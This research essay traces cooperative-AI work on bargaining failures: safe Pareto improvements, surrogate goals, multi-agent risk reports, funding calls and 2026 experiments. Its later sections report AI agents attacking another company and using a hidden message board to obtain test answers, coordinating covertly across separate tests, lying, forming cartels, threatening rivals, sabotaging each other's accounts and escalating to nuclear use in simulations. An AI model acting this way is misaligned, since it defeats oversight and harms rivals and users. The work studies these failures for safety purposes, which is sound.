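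Bob can prepare for this by making his agent care about a surrogate that is harmless to him, such as Alice burning $100 of her own money. If the agent minds this exactly as much as the advertisements, Alice can threaten to burn the money instead. She is just as likely to get what she wants, and Bob loses nothing if she carries out the threat. To give Alice a reason to switch, Bob can make the agent care slightly more about the surrogate than about the advertisements, so that she can make an equally effective threat with a little less money.

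This leaves Alice no worse off, whereas she would lose if Bob's agent refused every threat. Bob also doesn't need to know how strong Alice's position is, as he would if he wanted to buy her off with a fixed payment. But Alice has to believe that the agent really cares about the surrogate goal.

Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues (2026), in *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents*, tested whether language models can behave in this way. They wrote 101 scenarios, each with an ordinary threat and an equally expensive threat to burn money, and compared four methods of getting a model to react alike to both:

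| Method | How it works |
|---|---|
| Prompting | Explain surrogate goals to the model and ask it to adopt one |
| Fine-tuning | Train the model to answer the surrogate threat as it would have answered the ordinary one |
| Three steps | Detect a surrogate threat, translate it into the ordinary threat, then respond to the translation |
| Three steps with training | The same, using a model trained to translate |

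The three-step method starts a new conversation for each step, so the model responding to the threat receives only the translation. If the conversation also showed that the original threat was harmless, the model might be less likely to give in.

Fine-tuning and a three-step method matched the two kinds of response about equally well, and both did far better than prompting. The three-step method also had the mildest side effects, because it passes along unchanged anything that isn't a surrogate threat. Oesterheld and colleagues fine-tuned only GPT-3.5, which was very old by 2026, so newer models may need less help. The experiments also cover only the target's behavior, and don't show that a threatener would notice the surrogate goal, believe in it and redirect the threat.

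Simulated conflict needs both sides to take part. The parties bargain as they otherwise would, but if they fail to agree, they accept the result of a simulated war instead of fighting a real one. Clifton's 2019 agenda used such a simulator to show that an indivisible prize need not cause a war. Simulated conflict is one of the two main examples of an SPI in DiGiovanni's *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda*, which CLR published in April 2026. DiGiovanni mentions single combat between champions as a possible historical precedent.

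Making a conflict less destructive can be an improvement even if the conflict still happens. In another of DiGiovanni's examples, two AI systems negotiate over the values of their successor. One insists on a 50% share, while the other demands 80% and will set off a doomsday device if refused. Each could commit to settling a deadlock by competing for control without doomsday devices, provided the other has made the same commitment. They could do this without changing their demands or accepting each other's idea of a fair share.

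### A worked example: why demands must not rise

In the earlier example of two systems dividing 100 units, each could yield or lock in a demand for 60, and if both locked in, they got nothing.

Suppose they agree to replace the fight with a simulated one that leaves each of them 30 units:

| | Chance that each locks in | Chance of conflict | Each expects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real fight, worth 0 to each | 0.2 | 4% | 48 |
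| Simulated fight, worth 30 to each, demands unchanged | 0.2 | 4% | 49.2 |
| Simulated fight, worth 30 to each, demands adjusted | 0.5 | 25% | 45 |

If neither system changes its behaviour, each gains 30 units in the 4% of cases that end in conflict, which raises its expected payoff by 1.2. But each now has less reason to avoid conflict. If p is the chance that the other system locks in, locking in is worth 60(1 − p) + 30p and yielding is worth 50(1 − p) + 40p. These are equal at p = 0.5. Conflict becomes more than six times as common, and both systems end up worse off than without the agreement.

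Each system's expected payoff under the agreement is 50 − 20p², so the agreement helps as long as p stays below about 0.32. Economists call this kind of problem moral hazard. A driver with generous insurance may take more risks, and here the agreement insures both systems in the same way.

DiGiovanni describes two conditions that might prevent it. One, participation independence, requires a system to make the same demands whether or not the other joins the agreement. A system breaks this condition if it locks in more often because it sees that the other has joined. When the condition holds, joining can't weaken anyone's bargaining position, so each side has much less reason to stay out.

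Foreknowledge independence is stricter because it requires a system to make the same demands as if it had known beforehand that the other would not join. Suppose each system expects the other to sign, and therefore chooses a 0.5 chance of locking in before seeing whether the other has signed. These choices satisfy participation independence because they don't depend on what the other system actually did, but the systems still expect only 45 units. Participation independence is therefore not enough to make the agreement worthwhile in this example, though DiGiovanni considers it an open question whether agents need the stricter condition in general.

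The order of decisions may matter a great deal. If Bob's agent adopts its surrogate goal first and then decides how hard to bargain, it dislikes the surrogate threat as much as a real one, so it has no reason to raise its demands. But if Bob sets the demands himself, he can make reckless ones, because he knows that any threat will target something he doesn't care about.

### When would each agent choose to take part?

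An agreement can be good for everyone and still fail because each side is afraid to offer it. DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé looked for conditions under which every agent would want to take part in such an agreement in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (2024). All three worked at CLR, and the paper appeared at AAMAS in 2025.

In one model, agents act through programs that can read each other's code. Each agent has beliefs, possibly mistaken, about which programs the others will use. In the model's example, two people's assistants are arranging a meeting. Slot 1 is worth 3 to the first person and 1 to the second, and slot 2 is the reverse. Slot 3 is worth 1 to each. If the assistants choose different slots, there is no meeting and both people get 0. Each assistant may insist on its owner's favourite slot because it expects the other to give way.

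A "renegotiation program" adds a few steps to whatever the assistant was going to do:

1. Check whether the other program is also willing to renegotiate. If not, behave as originally planned.
2. Work out what would happen if both followed their original plans.
3. If both programs propose the same improvement on that outcome, carry it out.
4. Otherwise, follow the original plans.

The two assistants could both propose slot 3 whenever they would otherwise have failed to agree. DiGiovanni and colleagues proved that, under certain assumptions, an agent never expects to lose by adding these steps. The most important assumption is that others won't punish the agent for being willing to renegotiate. If a rival would treat that willingness as weakness and demand more, the proof doesn't apply.

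The agents still have to propose the same improvement, and choosing one may recreate the original dispute. Oesterheld and Conitzer call this the SPI selection problem. They suggested that an agent could accept whichever SPI the other side prefers, since even that SPI usually leaves the agent better off. DiGiovanni and colleagues instead have each program announce a set of acceptable outcomes, which can depend on the other program, and then choose from the overlap.

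They found that agents should be willing to include outcomes that give each side at least as much as the efficient agreement that is worst for it. An agreement is efficient if no alternative would help one side without hurting the other. In the meeting example, the guaranteed payoff is 1 each. In the division of 100 units, it is 40 each, which is what a system gets when it yields completely. The two systems could take 40 each and destroy the remaining 20.

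If an agent offers a fallback that gives its rival more than the rival would have got by conceding, the rival may do better by refusing to concede. Destroying 20 units removes that incentive by keeping the fallback at exactly 40.

It doesn't remove every temptation to lock in. Suppose both systems in the example can always count on 40 units after a clash. Locking in now gives a system 60 if its rival yields and 40 if it doesn't, while yielding gives 50 or 40, so locking in is never worse. If both reason this way, each gets 40, less than the 48 it expected at the start. DiGiovanni later acknowledged that the 2024 method is open to exploitation because it offers its fallback too freely. The natural fix is to offer the 40 units only to a rival that hasn't raised its demands in response. DiGiovanni thinks this is straightforward but hasn't yet confirmed it formally.

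The proofs also rest on the strong assumptions that the agents choose their programs at the same time, know each other's payoffs, can read each other's code perfectly, and renegotiate when they are otherwise indifferent. A companion explanation, the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Individually incentivized safe Pareto improvements in open-source bargaining*, adds the familiar warning that transparency can also encourage aggressive commitments.

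### Keeping conflict unpleasant

Other papers try to rely on weaker commitments or to find SPIs in more games. *Promises Made, Promises Kept* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2025) uses promises that others can check afterwards from what happened, such as a promise not to use a certain weapon. This is more realistic than asking rivals to hand over their source code.

They also developed "token games", in which players first commit to how they will act for each combination of meaningless labels, then each choose a label. *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2026) adds payments and an outside investor, which suggests an answer to the problem of rising demands.

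To apply the method to the division of 100 units, the systems choose the labels "lock in" and "yield" as before, but commit never to fight. If both choose "lock in", they divide the 100 units peacefully and then pay all of it to the investor, which leaves each with nothing, just as a fight would. An investor who expects this to happen 4% of the time should pay up to 4 units in advance for the right to that payment. If the investor pays 4 units and the systems split them equally, each expects 50 units instead of 48.

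Because each system receives the extra 2 units whatever happens, neither has a reason to lock in more often. A clash is as bad for them as before, but someone else now gets the value it would have destroyed. Sauerberg and Oesterheld assume that value can pass between the parties without loss and that the investor can't influence the game. They also suggest hiding the price until the game is over, so that the players can't learn from it.

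This might work between two companies, but it is harder to imagine who would buy such a contract from the two most powerful AI systems in the world, or how the investor would collect payment.

To see how often SPIs exist, Sauerberg and Oesterheld generated random two-player games with three to nine options per player, 50,000 of each size. Letting players destroy some of their own gains or pay each other produced SPIs noticeably more often than the earlier methods, and payments helped most. But payments tended to make it harder to agree on which SPI to use, because money gives the players one more thing to divide. Random games also aren't a sample of the disputes that AI systems are likely to have.

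### What CLR planned in 2026

DiGiovanni expects advanced AI systems to use SPIs by default. The agenda addresses the chance that they won't, because an early system or its developers have either made SPIs unavailable or given others a reason to refuse them. For instance, a developer might forbid a system from changing its values without human approval. This is a sensible precaution against misalignment, but if a war had killed everyone who could approve, the system could no longer adopt a surrogate goal. DiGiovanni suggests an exception for surrogate goals when the system can't reach any human.

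CLR plans to test current models for clear mistakes. A model fails if it recommends an irreversible commitment that would rule out SPIs, or if it doesn't suggest an SPI where one would obviously help. It also fails if it misunderstands a definition it has just read, or is overconfident about questions on which experts disagree. The tests would start with ordinary conversations and move on to negotiations between agents and simulated diplomacy. CLR would share the results with safety teams at AI companies and try simple remedies, such as giving the model material on SPIs to read.

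The agenda also includes plans for a "pitch" to the technical staff who decide how companies train and deploy their models. The pitch would explain SPIs, show examples of models undermining them, and propose low-effort ways to preserve the option of using SPIs later, such as including good explanations in the training data. It would not yet ask companies to make their models use SPIs. This caution is reasonable, since the theory is unfinished and a badly timed commitment could do harm.

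DiGiovanni lists several open questions. The 2024 results assume that agents commit at the same time. Unpublished work suggests that this assumption isn't necessary, but CLR still has to check this. A rival might also base its demands on a crude test, such as whether its opponent uses SPIs at all, and bargain harder against anyone who does. And it isn't clear whether SPIs still work when agents can't verify how a rival would have behaved in other circumstances. A surrogate goal might avoid this problem, because a rival would only need to check that the goal had changed.

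DiGiovanni disputes the old objection that more capable systems could solve all this later, arguing that some mistakes will be irreversible and that progress in general ability may not improve careful reasoning about unfamiliar ways of bargaining. CLR found the models it tried mostly poor at reasoning about SPIs, even when given a good deal of background material. It still plans to hand some questions over to models as they improve, and is building a benchmark to learn which tasks it can trust them with.

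These answers support modest preparation more than urgency. DiGiovanni expects that clear failures may appear in only a small fraction of high-stakes prompts, and acknowledges that results from current models may not apply to later ones. The case for the work depends mainly on how bad the conflicts would be.

### Malicious traits

The other programme at the Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR) concerns systems whose goals include doing harm. By 2025 most of its experiments were about "personas", bundles of character traits that appear together in a language model. The traits of interest, according to CLR's summary of its current work, are spitefulness, sadism and punitiveness.

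Much of this research concerns emergent misalignment, in which a model trained on one narrow kind of bad behaviour becomes malicious in unrelated situations. The Center on Long-Term Risk collaborated on the paper that first described it and led work on "inoculation prompting", a simple technique to stop such behaviour from spreading. Anthropic researchers found that a similar method reduced reward hacking, in which a model exploits flaws in how its trainers score it.

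One unpublished project is closer to the original concern. It studies whether a model trained on games of pure conflict becomes spiteful in other settings. Such training never distinguishes between helping oneself and hurting an opponent. CAIF and the Foresight Institute, a technology charity, funded the project.

Clifton suggested in 2021 that some training might reproduce the conditions under which people evolved spite. For example, an agent might come to enjoy punishing those who don't go along with its preferred outcome, or might harm others to show how much it is willing to lose in a dispute. A system with such motives could carry out a threat even when an SPI was available, so CLR needs this programme as well as the one on bargaining. But most of the persona research would be worth doing for ordinary safety reasons, and a reader could follow it without hearing about AI conflict.

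### Who did the work and who supported it

| Work | Researchers | Support or outlet |
|---|---|---|
| Normative disagreement, 2021 | Stastny and colleagues, mostly linked to CLR | CLR and the funder Open Philanthropy, among others, supported individual authors |
| SPIs for representatives, 2021 and 2022 | Oesterheld and Conitzer, at Duke | National Science Foundation; AAMAS and a journal |
| SPIs between programs, 2024 | DiGiovanni and colleagues, at CLR | AAMAS |
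| Promises that others can check, 2025 | Sauerberg and Oesterheld | CAIF hosted a talk on SPIs by Sauerberg in 2026 |
| Surrogate goals in language models, 2026 | Oesterheld and colleagues, including Clifton and Conitzer | Posted in April 2026 |
| Payments and outside investors, 2026 | Sauerberg and Oesterheld, at Texas and Carnegie Mellon | Posted in November 2026 |

Oesterheld and Conitzer also wrote a more theoretical sequel, *Choosing What Game to Play without Selecting Equilibria* (2025). The Future of Life Institute, a charity, funded Oesterheld's work on it through a doctoral fellowship on existential risk.

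Academic researchers therefore did much of the mathematics on SPIs. Some of their support came from outside cooperative AI, since the National Science Foundation funds all kinds of science and AAMAS was almost two decades old when the field got its name. The field also contributed. Dafoe helped write the 2021 paper, and CAIF and its funder funded Conitzer's laboratory at Carnegie Mellon. Sauerberg's talk, announced in Cooperative AI Foundation's *Safe Pareto Improvements* (2026), opened a series for the foundation's fellows. Sauerberg had earlier been a summer fellow at CLR and a visitor at Conitzer's laboratory.

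All seven papers have at least one author who had worked or trained at CLR or its predecessor, partly because these papers descend most directly from CLR's ideas. But five years after the field began, the same few people still appear on paper after paper. The broader field gave them colleagues, places to publish and some money, without yet producing many researchers who took up these problems independently.

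The work closest to practical use stayed almost entirely at the Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR), including the study of when agents would accept a safe Pareto improvement (SPI), the planned tests of current models and the pitch to companies. Even at CLR, this work competes with other priorities. When CLR asked donors for money to expand in 2026, it planned to hire up to three researchers to work on personas, another to study when its interventions would be safe to use, and a community coordinator. It listed no new post for SPI research.

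## 2025 and 2026: language-model agents and the return of conflict as a named risk

In 2019 Kokotajlo and Clifton had to imagine machines acting for rival owners, and the benchmarks that followed mostly tested narrow programs in small simulated environments. Language models that can act on a user's behalf made conflict between such machines a practical concern. According to *Scaling AI Safety for a Multi-Agent World*, a call for research proposals from the Cooperative AI Foundation, most deployments in 2026 still involve a team of agents under one person or firm, but agents with different owners are beginning to interact on shared online services.

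The field's public language changed too. In 2020, Dafoe and colleagues organised cooperative AI around four abilities that help agents cooperate. "Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI", by Hammond and colleagues, which CAIF published in February 2025, organised the subject by the ways groups of agents can fail.

### Three ways to fail

| Failure | What happens | An example the authors give |
|---|---|---|
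| Miscoordination | Agents with the same goal choose actions that don't fit together | Two language models, one trained on American driving rules and one on Indian rules, failed to clear a path for emergency vehicles in 31 of 40 simulations, against 2 of 40 without that training |
| Conflict | Agents with partly different goals end up with a result that could be better for one without being worse for another | Even the best of 15 language models exhausted shared resources, such as a lake's fish, in nearly half of all runs |
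| Collusion | Agents cooperate when people want them to compete | Pricing software raised petrol stations' margins by 28% in German markets with two competitors |

Hammond and colleagues use "conflict" much more broadly than it was used in 2019, to include lawsuits and the overfishing of a lake as well as war. They divide it into social dilemmas, military uses, and coercion and extortion. One of their social dilemmas is an assistant that books a table at every restaurant in town so that its user can choose later. Conflict was therefore a named risk again, but the term partly covered the kind of problem that Melting Pot had already been measuring.

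The 13 case studies give a rough idea of the balance. The authors class five as conflict. Two of these, on military escalation and automated deterrence, are about war or threats. The other three are about shared resources, financial market manipulation, and language models that fail to develop cooperation over successive generations.

According to a footnote in the same work, miscoordination should become rarer as AI systems get better at communicating, but conflict and collusion may get worse, because greater ability doesn't remove the clash between what the agents want and what would be good for everyone. In 2023, DiGiovanni made a similar argument about bargaining.

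Hammond and colleagues also list seven risk factors, any of which can contribute to more than one kind of failure:

| Risk factor | How it can do harm |
|---|---|
| Information asymmetries | An agent hides or misjudges something, and a deal falls through |
| Network effects | A small error spreads through many connected agents |
| Selection pressures | Training or competition favours deceptive or vengeful agents |
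| Destabilising dynamics | Agents react to each other in a loop, as in the 2010 flash crash |
| Commitment and trust | Agents can't make promises that others believe, or can make threats too easily |
| Emergent agency | A group acquires abilities or goals that none of its members has |
| Multi-agent security | Attackers exploit the connections between agents |

Information asymmetries, selection pressures and commitment overlap with the causes of conflict that Clifton listed in 2021. The other four come mostly from the study of complex systems and computer security, and would belong in the report even without any concern about war between AI systems.

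### What the 2025 report says about threats

In the chapter on commitment, Hammond and colleagues give about as much attention to the danger of too much commitment power as to the danger of too little. One of their examples is ransomware, software that locks a victim's files until the victim pays. A criminal can extort more money if victims believe they will get their files back after paying, so a way to make binding promises also makes extortion more profitable. Coercion with AI-controlled weapons might also become more common, because a machine could make a believable threat that depends on a complicated set of demands.

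Some commitments are believable only if no human can step in, which gives people a reason to hand the decision to a machine. If several actors do this, their commitments may be incompatible. The paper uses the phrase "commitment race" here, citing Kokotajlo's 2019 post, and gives the race one sentence. A longer case study describes the Soviet "Dead Hand" system, which was meant to guarantee a nuclear launch even if the country's leaders were incapacitated, and a 2003 accident in which an automated American missile defence system shot down a British plane and killed both people on board. The operators had a minute to override the system and chose to trust it, so leaving a person in the loop isn't always enough.

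The remedies are fairly modest. Hammond and colleagues suggest keeping people involved in high-stakes decisions and designing agents that can renegotiate a commitment when circumstances change. They also favour reputation systems, which they think are harder to use for threats than commitment devices are. To get a reputation for carrying out threats at a loss to itself, an agent has to take those losses and then escape punishment.

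In 2020, Dafoe and colleagues treated coercion as a side effect of their research and used the phrase "near catastrophe" for the Cuban Missile Crisis. In 2025, Hammond and colleagues wrote that inflexible commitments by AI systems risk "catastrophic outcomes". The 2020 paper pointed the field "towards social dilemmas", which Hammond and colleagues listed under conflict, alongside war and extortion. They explain that earlier agendas dealt with the capabilities agents need, while theirs deals with "the concrete mechanisms via which failures can occur". Some of the change therefore reflects the papers' different purposes, since people listing risks will name more of them than people proposing a science of cooperation, even if both are equally worried.

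The concern about catastrophe returned less fully than the concern about conflict. Hammond and colleagues say that capable, aligned agents with very similar goals could still produce arbitrarily disastrous results. But they treat existential risk as a more speculative subject that others have covered, and say they prefer concrete examples on a more modest scale.

### The June 2026 funding call

On 11 June 2026 CAIF and four partners offered up to $10 million for research on the safety of many interacting agents. Google DeepMind's *Investing in multi-agent AI safety research* (2026) names the others as Schmidt Sciences, a philanthropic funder; the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British government body; and Google.org, the company's charitable arm. A single project can receive up to $1 million over one or two years, so the money would pay for about ten of the largest. The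 call has four priorities:

| Priority | What the funders want |
|---|---|
| Sandboxes and testbeds | Realistic, repeatable environments in which many agents interact over long periods |
| The science of agent networks | Ways to predict when a group will gain new abilities, become unstable or fail |
| Agent infrastructure | Stress tests of the systems that agents use for identity, reputation and commitment |
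| Oversight and control | Ways to detect collusion, trace a failure to its source and intervene |

Schmidt Sciences' *Scaling AI Safety for a Multi-Agent World* sets out the detailed agenda, with 13 research directions under the last three priorities. One of them covers methods that let agents bind themselves without an outside enforcer, and the funders are especially interested in commitments that depend on each other and can be revoked. They also ask for defences against threats and against malicious delegates, meaning agents that misuse a task they have been given.

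The funders name neither incompatible commitments nor extortion. A good proposal on commitment races could still qualify, because they say their list is only guidance and ask for approaches that reduce the downside risks of commitment. But the applicant would have to explain how the work fits the call.

There are ten exclusions, and half of them would rule out kinds of work that were prominent in the field's first years:

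| What the funders exclude | Earlier work of roughly that kind |
|---|---|
| Making agents better at cooperating in general, without a clear safety purpose | Much of the 2020 agenda |
| AI that helps people cooperate with each other | CAIF's grant to Harvard for humanitarian negotiation |
| Making individual agents more cooperative, and testing them only alone or in pairs | Tests of surrogate goals in language models |
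| Toy games, without a credible way to extend the results to realistic agents | LOLA and M-FOS in Chicken, and safe Pareto improvements in small games |
| Purely conceptual work with no path to a technical result | Kokotajlo's post on commitment races |

The other five exclusions are the safety of single agents, solutions that need one overseer in charge of every agent, unequal access to AI, standard remedies applied without adapting them to AI, and commercial products.

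The exclusions at the top of the table should please anyone who thought cooperative AI had become too mild, because tools that help people cooperate, the area Rohin Shah felt best about in 2021, no longer qualify for funding. But the exclusions in the lower rows cover much of the work that dealt most directly with threats. The catastrophe that Kokotajlo described needs only two powerful systems, and researchers have mostly studied it through theory and very small games. The funders' request for more realism was reasonable, because Hammond and colleagues point out that by early 2025 nobody had really transferred opponent shaping from simple learners to language models. Still, a researcher with a new theorem about bargaining between two superintelligent systems would have to seek funding elsewhere.

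Applications closed on 8 August, and the funders promised decisions in the autumn. The Cooperative AI Foundation's blog listed no awards as of 26 October 2026.

### What "multi-agent safety" came to mean

The Schmidt Sciences agenda contains the word "collusion" four times and "conflict" once, in a summary of the 2025 report. Google DeepMind's examples of what might go wrong are an unpredictable burst of economic activity and new security problems.

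International safety documents have a similar emphasis. More than 100 contributors from 13 countries took part in the work behind *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026). Neither its executive summary nor any of its section headings names conflict between AI systems. The closest term is "multi-agent stability", one of ten principles for managing the risks of agents. For agents in the economy, the priorities include adversarial tests of several agents working together, and ways to identify agents and trace what they do. The summary and headings show what the contributors wanted policymakers to notice, though they don't cover everything in the document.

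Governments have begun to treat agents with different owners as a separate problem. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), commissioned by the Australian government, sets out a framework for agents that work across organisations. Peace researchers at SIPRI come closer to the 2019 concern. They warn that interaction between agents could make it harder to predict how a cyber-incident will escalate, though the danger they describe starts with people attacking or misusing the agents.

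Recent incidents have pushed attention further towards collusion. *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* (Anderson, 2026), written for CAIF, describes three cases. OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test set up a hidden message board and attacked another company, Hugging Face, to get the answers. Copies of Anthropic's Mythos 5 used public code repositories to coordinate across tests that should have been separate. A hacking group split an espionage campaign into innocent-looking tasks for different copies of Claude. In these cases, AI systems worked together when they shouldn't have, or people used them together to get around safeguards, but the systems did not fight each other.

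Anderson does write about existential risk, but mainly fears that many agents will turn dangerous at once because they share a model or copy one another. This is nearly the opposite of a commitment race, and closer to Andrew Critch's worry about machines that cooperate with one another and leave people out.

By late 2026, "multi-agent safety" mostly meant collusion, security (including fraud) and instability, with conflict as one topic among several. The field could include catastrophic conflict between AI systems, but someone who had read only the funding call could easily miss that.

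Anderson gives a good reason not to treat collusion as the only danger. In a simulated business contest called Vending Bench Arena, Claude began to lie, form cartels, threaten rivals and refuse refunds. Anthropic attributed this partly to training meant to help the model resist hostile agents, and the behaviour disappeared from Opus 4.8 once Anthropic left that training out.

### Nuclear crises between language models

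Researchers can now test some of the 2019 predictions on systems that can recognize threats. In one such test, Project Kahn, Kenneth Payne of King's College London had three language models play the leaders of rival nuclear powers (*AI Arms and Influence*, 2026). Each pair of models played six games and each model played itself once, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

On each turn, each player assesses the situation, predicts the other's move, announces an intention and then chooses an action, which can differ from the announcement. Both choose at the same time from 30 options that run from surrender to all-out nuclear war. Occasionally the game replaces an action with a more aggressive one, and only the player whose action was replaced knows it was an accident.

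| Model | Won without a deadline | Won with a deadline | Used tactical nuclear weapons | Reached all-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 6 of 6 | 2 of 6 | 86% | 0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 0 of 4 | 6 of 8 | 64% | 14% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1 of 4 | 3 of 8 | 79% | 7% |

At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of the games. All-out war was much rarer. Models reached it three times, and in two of those the accident rule had pushed GPT-5.2 beyond the option it chose. No model picked any of the eight options that involved a concession. The mildest option models chose was to return to the starting position, which they did in about 7% of moves.

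Threats seldom worked. Opponents reduced their own level of violence after only 25% of the 268 moves at the nuclear level, which ranged from alerts to actual strikes, and after 18% of the moves that crossed the threshold of tactical use. This fits two sides that have each decided not to give way, but not Kokotajlo's "cowards", who comply with any threat they believe. The 25% is hard to interpret without knowing how often opponents backed down after milder moves. The 268 moves also come from only 21 games, and one early decision could affect the rest of a game.

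Payne concludes that conflict came faster when both sides were credible. The evidence is weak and comes from one game per model, in which the model played itself. Two copies of Claude, both highly credible, went nuclear on turn 4, and their game ended by turn 7. But two copies of GPT-5.2 were just as credible, and their game lasted the full 40 turns without going beyond nuclear signalling. The two copies of Gemini had little credibility and went nuclear on turn 1.

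The effect of deadlines looks more solid. Without a deadline, GPT-5.2 was so restrained that its opponents stopped responding to its warnings, and it lost every such game against another model. When it faced certain defeat by a fixed turn, it escalated sharply and won six games out of eight. Each deadline was tied to a particular scenario, so some of the difference may come from the scenarios rather than the deadlines. Even so, a developer who had tested GPT-5.2 only in open-ended crises would have badly underestimated how sharply it could escalate.

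The rules also encouraged escalation. The scenarios gave one country a leader inclined to take risks, and some included a warning to a player that its opportunity might not come again. Every game ended with a winner, so a compromise couldn't count as a success for both sides. Payne calls the scenarios "deliberately artificial" and doesn't suggest letting language models make nuclear decisions. Human players might have escalated under these rules too, but Payne had none for comparison. Payne does cite earlier work by Lamparth and colleagues in which language models were significantly more aggressive than national security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China.

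Players in this game are not bound by what they announce. Project Kahn therefore tests threats, bluffing and misreading, but not the irreversible commitments that made the 2019 argument so alarming.

### Turf wars, contracts and haggling

An experiment with much lower stakes is in some ways closer to the original concern. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes a test based on something the company had seen in real deployments. Three copies of the same Claude model were each told to rewrite the same software in a different programming language, and none knew at first that the others existed. The researchers watched for four hours and ran 120 trials with each model they tested.

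All the models soon assumed that the others were obstructing them on purpose. They disabled each other's accounts, wrote programs that repeatedly shut down a rival's work, and disguised malicious code as someone else's. Most runs with the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or were never settled, while 98% of runs with Mythos 5 ended in a truce.

Each agent was only doing what its user had asked, so this is a small example of conflict between obedient agents. It also involves two of the causes on Clifton's list, since the agents misread innocent acts as hostile, and some locked out their rivals before discussing anything. What they were competing for was also hard to divide. But the software belonged to one owner, and in many of the truces the agents explained the problem and asked a person to decide. This is roughly how Paul Christiano expected aligned systems to handle disputes.

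The trend towards truces is encouraging, but some runs with Mythos Preview and Mythos 5 began with one agent locking out the others, and the truce came later. Anthropic notes that a more capable model can take forceful action faster. If the action is permanent, a later truce doesn't help.

The agents were also copies of one another. Hammond and colleagues mention a theory that this should help, because an agent that expects its copy to make the same choice has a reason to cooperate. In another of Anthropic's tests, a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma in which the agents could talk, the copies did make the same choice, but they all defected at once instead of cooperating.

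Several other 2026 studies deal more directly with bargaining and commitment. *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* (2026) lets language-model agents write and carry out their own binding agreements in bargaining tasks with several resources to trade. The agents did poorly when their positions were unequal. This resembles the asymmetric version of Bach or Stravinsky, in which simple learners failed because they had different ideas of a fair result. Because contracts need both sides' consent, this design is better suited to studying promises than one-sided threats.

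In *Used Car Salesbots?* (2026), a buyer and a seller haggle by text over goods such as a bag of rice, each knowing things the other doesn't. Training a model to get better deals made it a stronger but less honest bargainer. When both sides trained together, the outcome favored the seller instead of settling at a fair midpoint, and the two together did worse than untrained models. A higher price only moves money from one side to the other, so the combined loss probably means that some worthwhile sales fell through. A company that trains its purchasing agent to get better deals might get this result without wanting conflict.

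Other new benchmarks use games further from the 2019 problem. In *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs* (2026), two agents choose each round whether to attack or wait, and any attack ends the game. A player does worst by waiting while the other attacks, so the game is a Prisoner's Dilemma rather than Chicken, even though it sounds like a commitment race. It suits the study of surprise attacks better than the study of conflicts in which both sides have refused to back down. *CoopEval* (2026) compares four families of mechanisms for sustaining cooperation, using six models and four social dilemmas, the kind of game the field has long preferred.

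Threats in ordinary language are harder to standardise. In one scenario that Oesterheld and colleagues wrote for their work on surrogate goals, an airline threatens to cancel a profitable route unless an airport lowers its fees. They varied whether the threat was subtle or obvious and whether the airline's tone was calm or aggressive, since a model might react to the wording as much as to the stakes.

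### How much simulations can tell us

Experiments like these can show that a failure is possible, and sometimes what makes it more likely. In Anthropic's test, models often didn't ask a human when their instructions clashed, although one could have argued beforehand that well-trained models would. Researchers can also use such experiments to compare models or training methods under the same conditions, which is probably their best use.

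They are much less useful for estimating how often deployed agents would fail. If a certain kind of dispute ends in disaster once in 200 times, the rate in one of the earlier examples, there is about a 55% chance of seeing no disasters in 120 independent trials. A test of that size can't distinguish a fairly dangerous system from a safe one if the danger is rare, and 21 games are even less informative.

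Results also go out of date quickly. The difference between Opus 4.6 and Mythos 5 in the turf wars was so large that Payne's findings about Claude Sonnet 4 may not apply to newer versions of Claude. A model might also behave differently because it has recognised that it is being tested, a problem Casper and Mindermann list as a priority for evaluation research. Real agents also have owners, contracts, spending limits and memories of past dealings, most of which these experiments leave out. Some of these would make conflict less likely, but others, such as an owner who rewards hard bargaining, could make it more likely.

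The part of the 2019 argument about devastating, irreversible commitments remains almost untested in language models. An agent in these studies can announce a threat, sign a contract or lock a rival out of a computer, but it can't rewrite itself so that it will carry out a threat years later. It would be unwise to build such an agent just to test the argument.

### Why conflict returned

One possible explanation for the change in language is that the early field preserved the concern until people were ready to hear it. The references support this, since Hammond and colleagues cite both Kokotajlo's post and Clifton's agenda, and their co-authors include Clifton, Oesterheld and Conitzer. The funders of the June 2026 call also name Clifton's agenda, Critch and Krueger's report and the 2020 paper among the works they build on. The timing fits too, because Hammond and colleagues published in February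 2025, when they could still describe groups of advanced agents as relatively rare, and nine months before Anthropic disclosed the espionage campaign.

The alternative is that the deployment of agents would have forced everyone to consider the subject. Payne's experiment draws mainly on Cold War scholarship about threats and misperception, and would make sense to a reader who had never heard of cooperative AI. Anthropic began its turf-war test because of something its own agents had done. Hammond and colleagues gave the coming deployment of agents as their reason for urgency, and a company can recognize that its agents sabotaging each other is a problem without a theory of commitment races.

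These explanations probably account for different parts of the change. Deployment explains why so many people became interested, and why they focus on collusion, security and instability, which they can already observe. Military scholars would have brought in threats and escalation, at least between states. But work on incompatible commitments between AI systems, extortion of one agent by another, and disputes over what counts as fair comes mostly from people who came from the early groups or who cite them. *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts*, for instance, presents binding agreements as an underexplored topic within cooperative AI and AI safety.

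Without that earlier work, somebody would presumably have rediscovered these problems, since the game theory is decades old. But that might have happened only after a serious failure, which for this kind of conflict could be too late. It is less clear how much the ideas influence what people do now. The awards from the June call will be a small test of that influence, because the agenda allows research on dangerous commitments but doesn't explicitly mention it.
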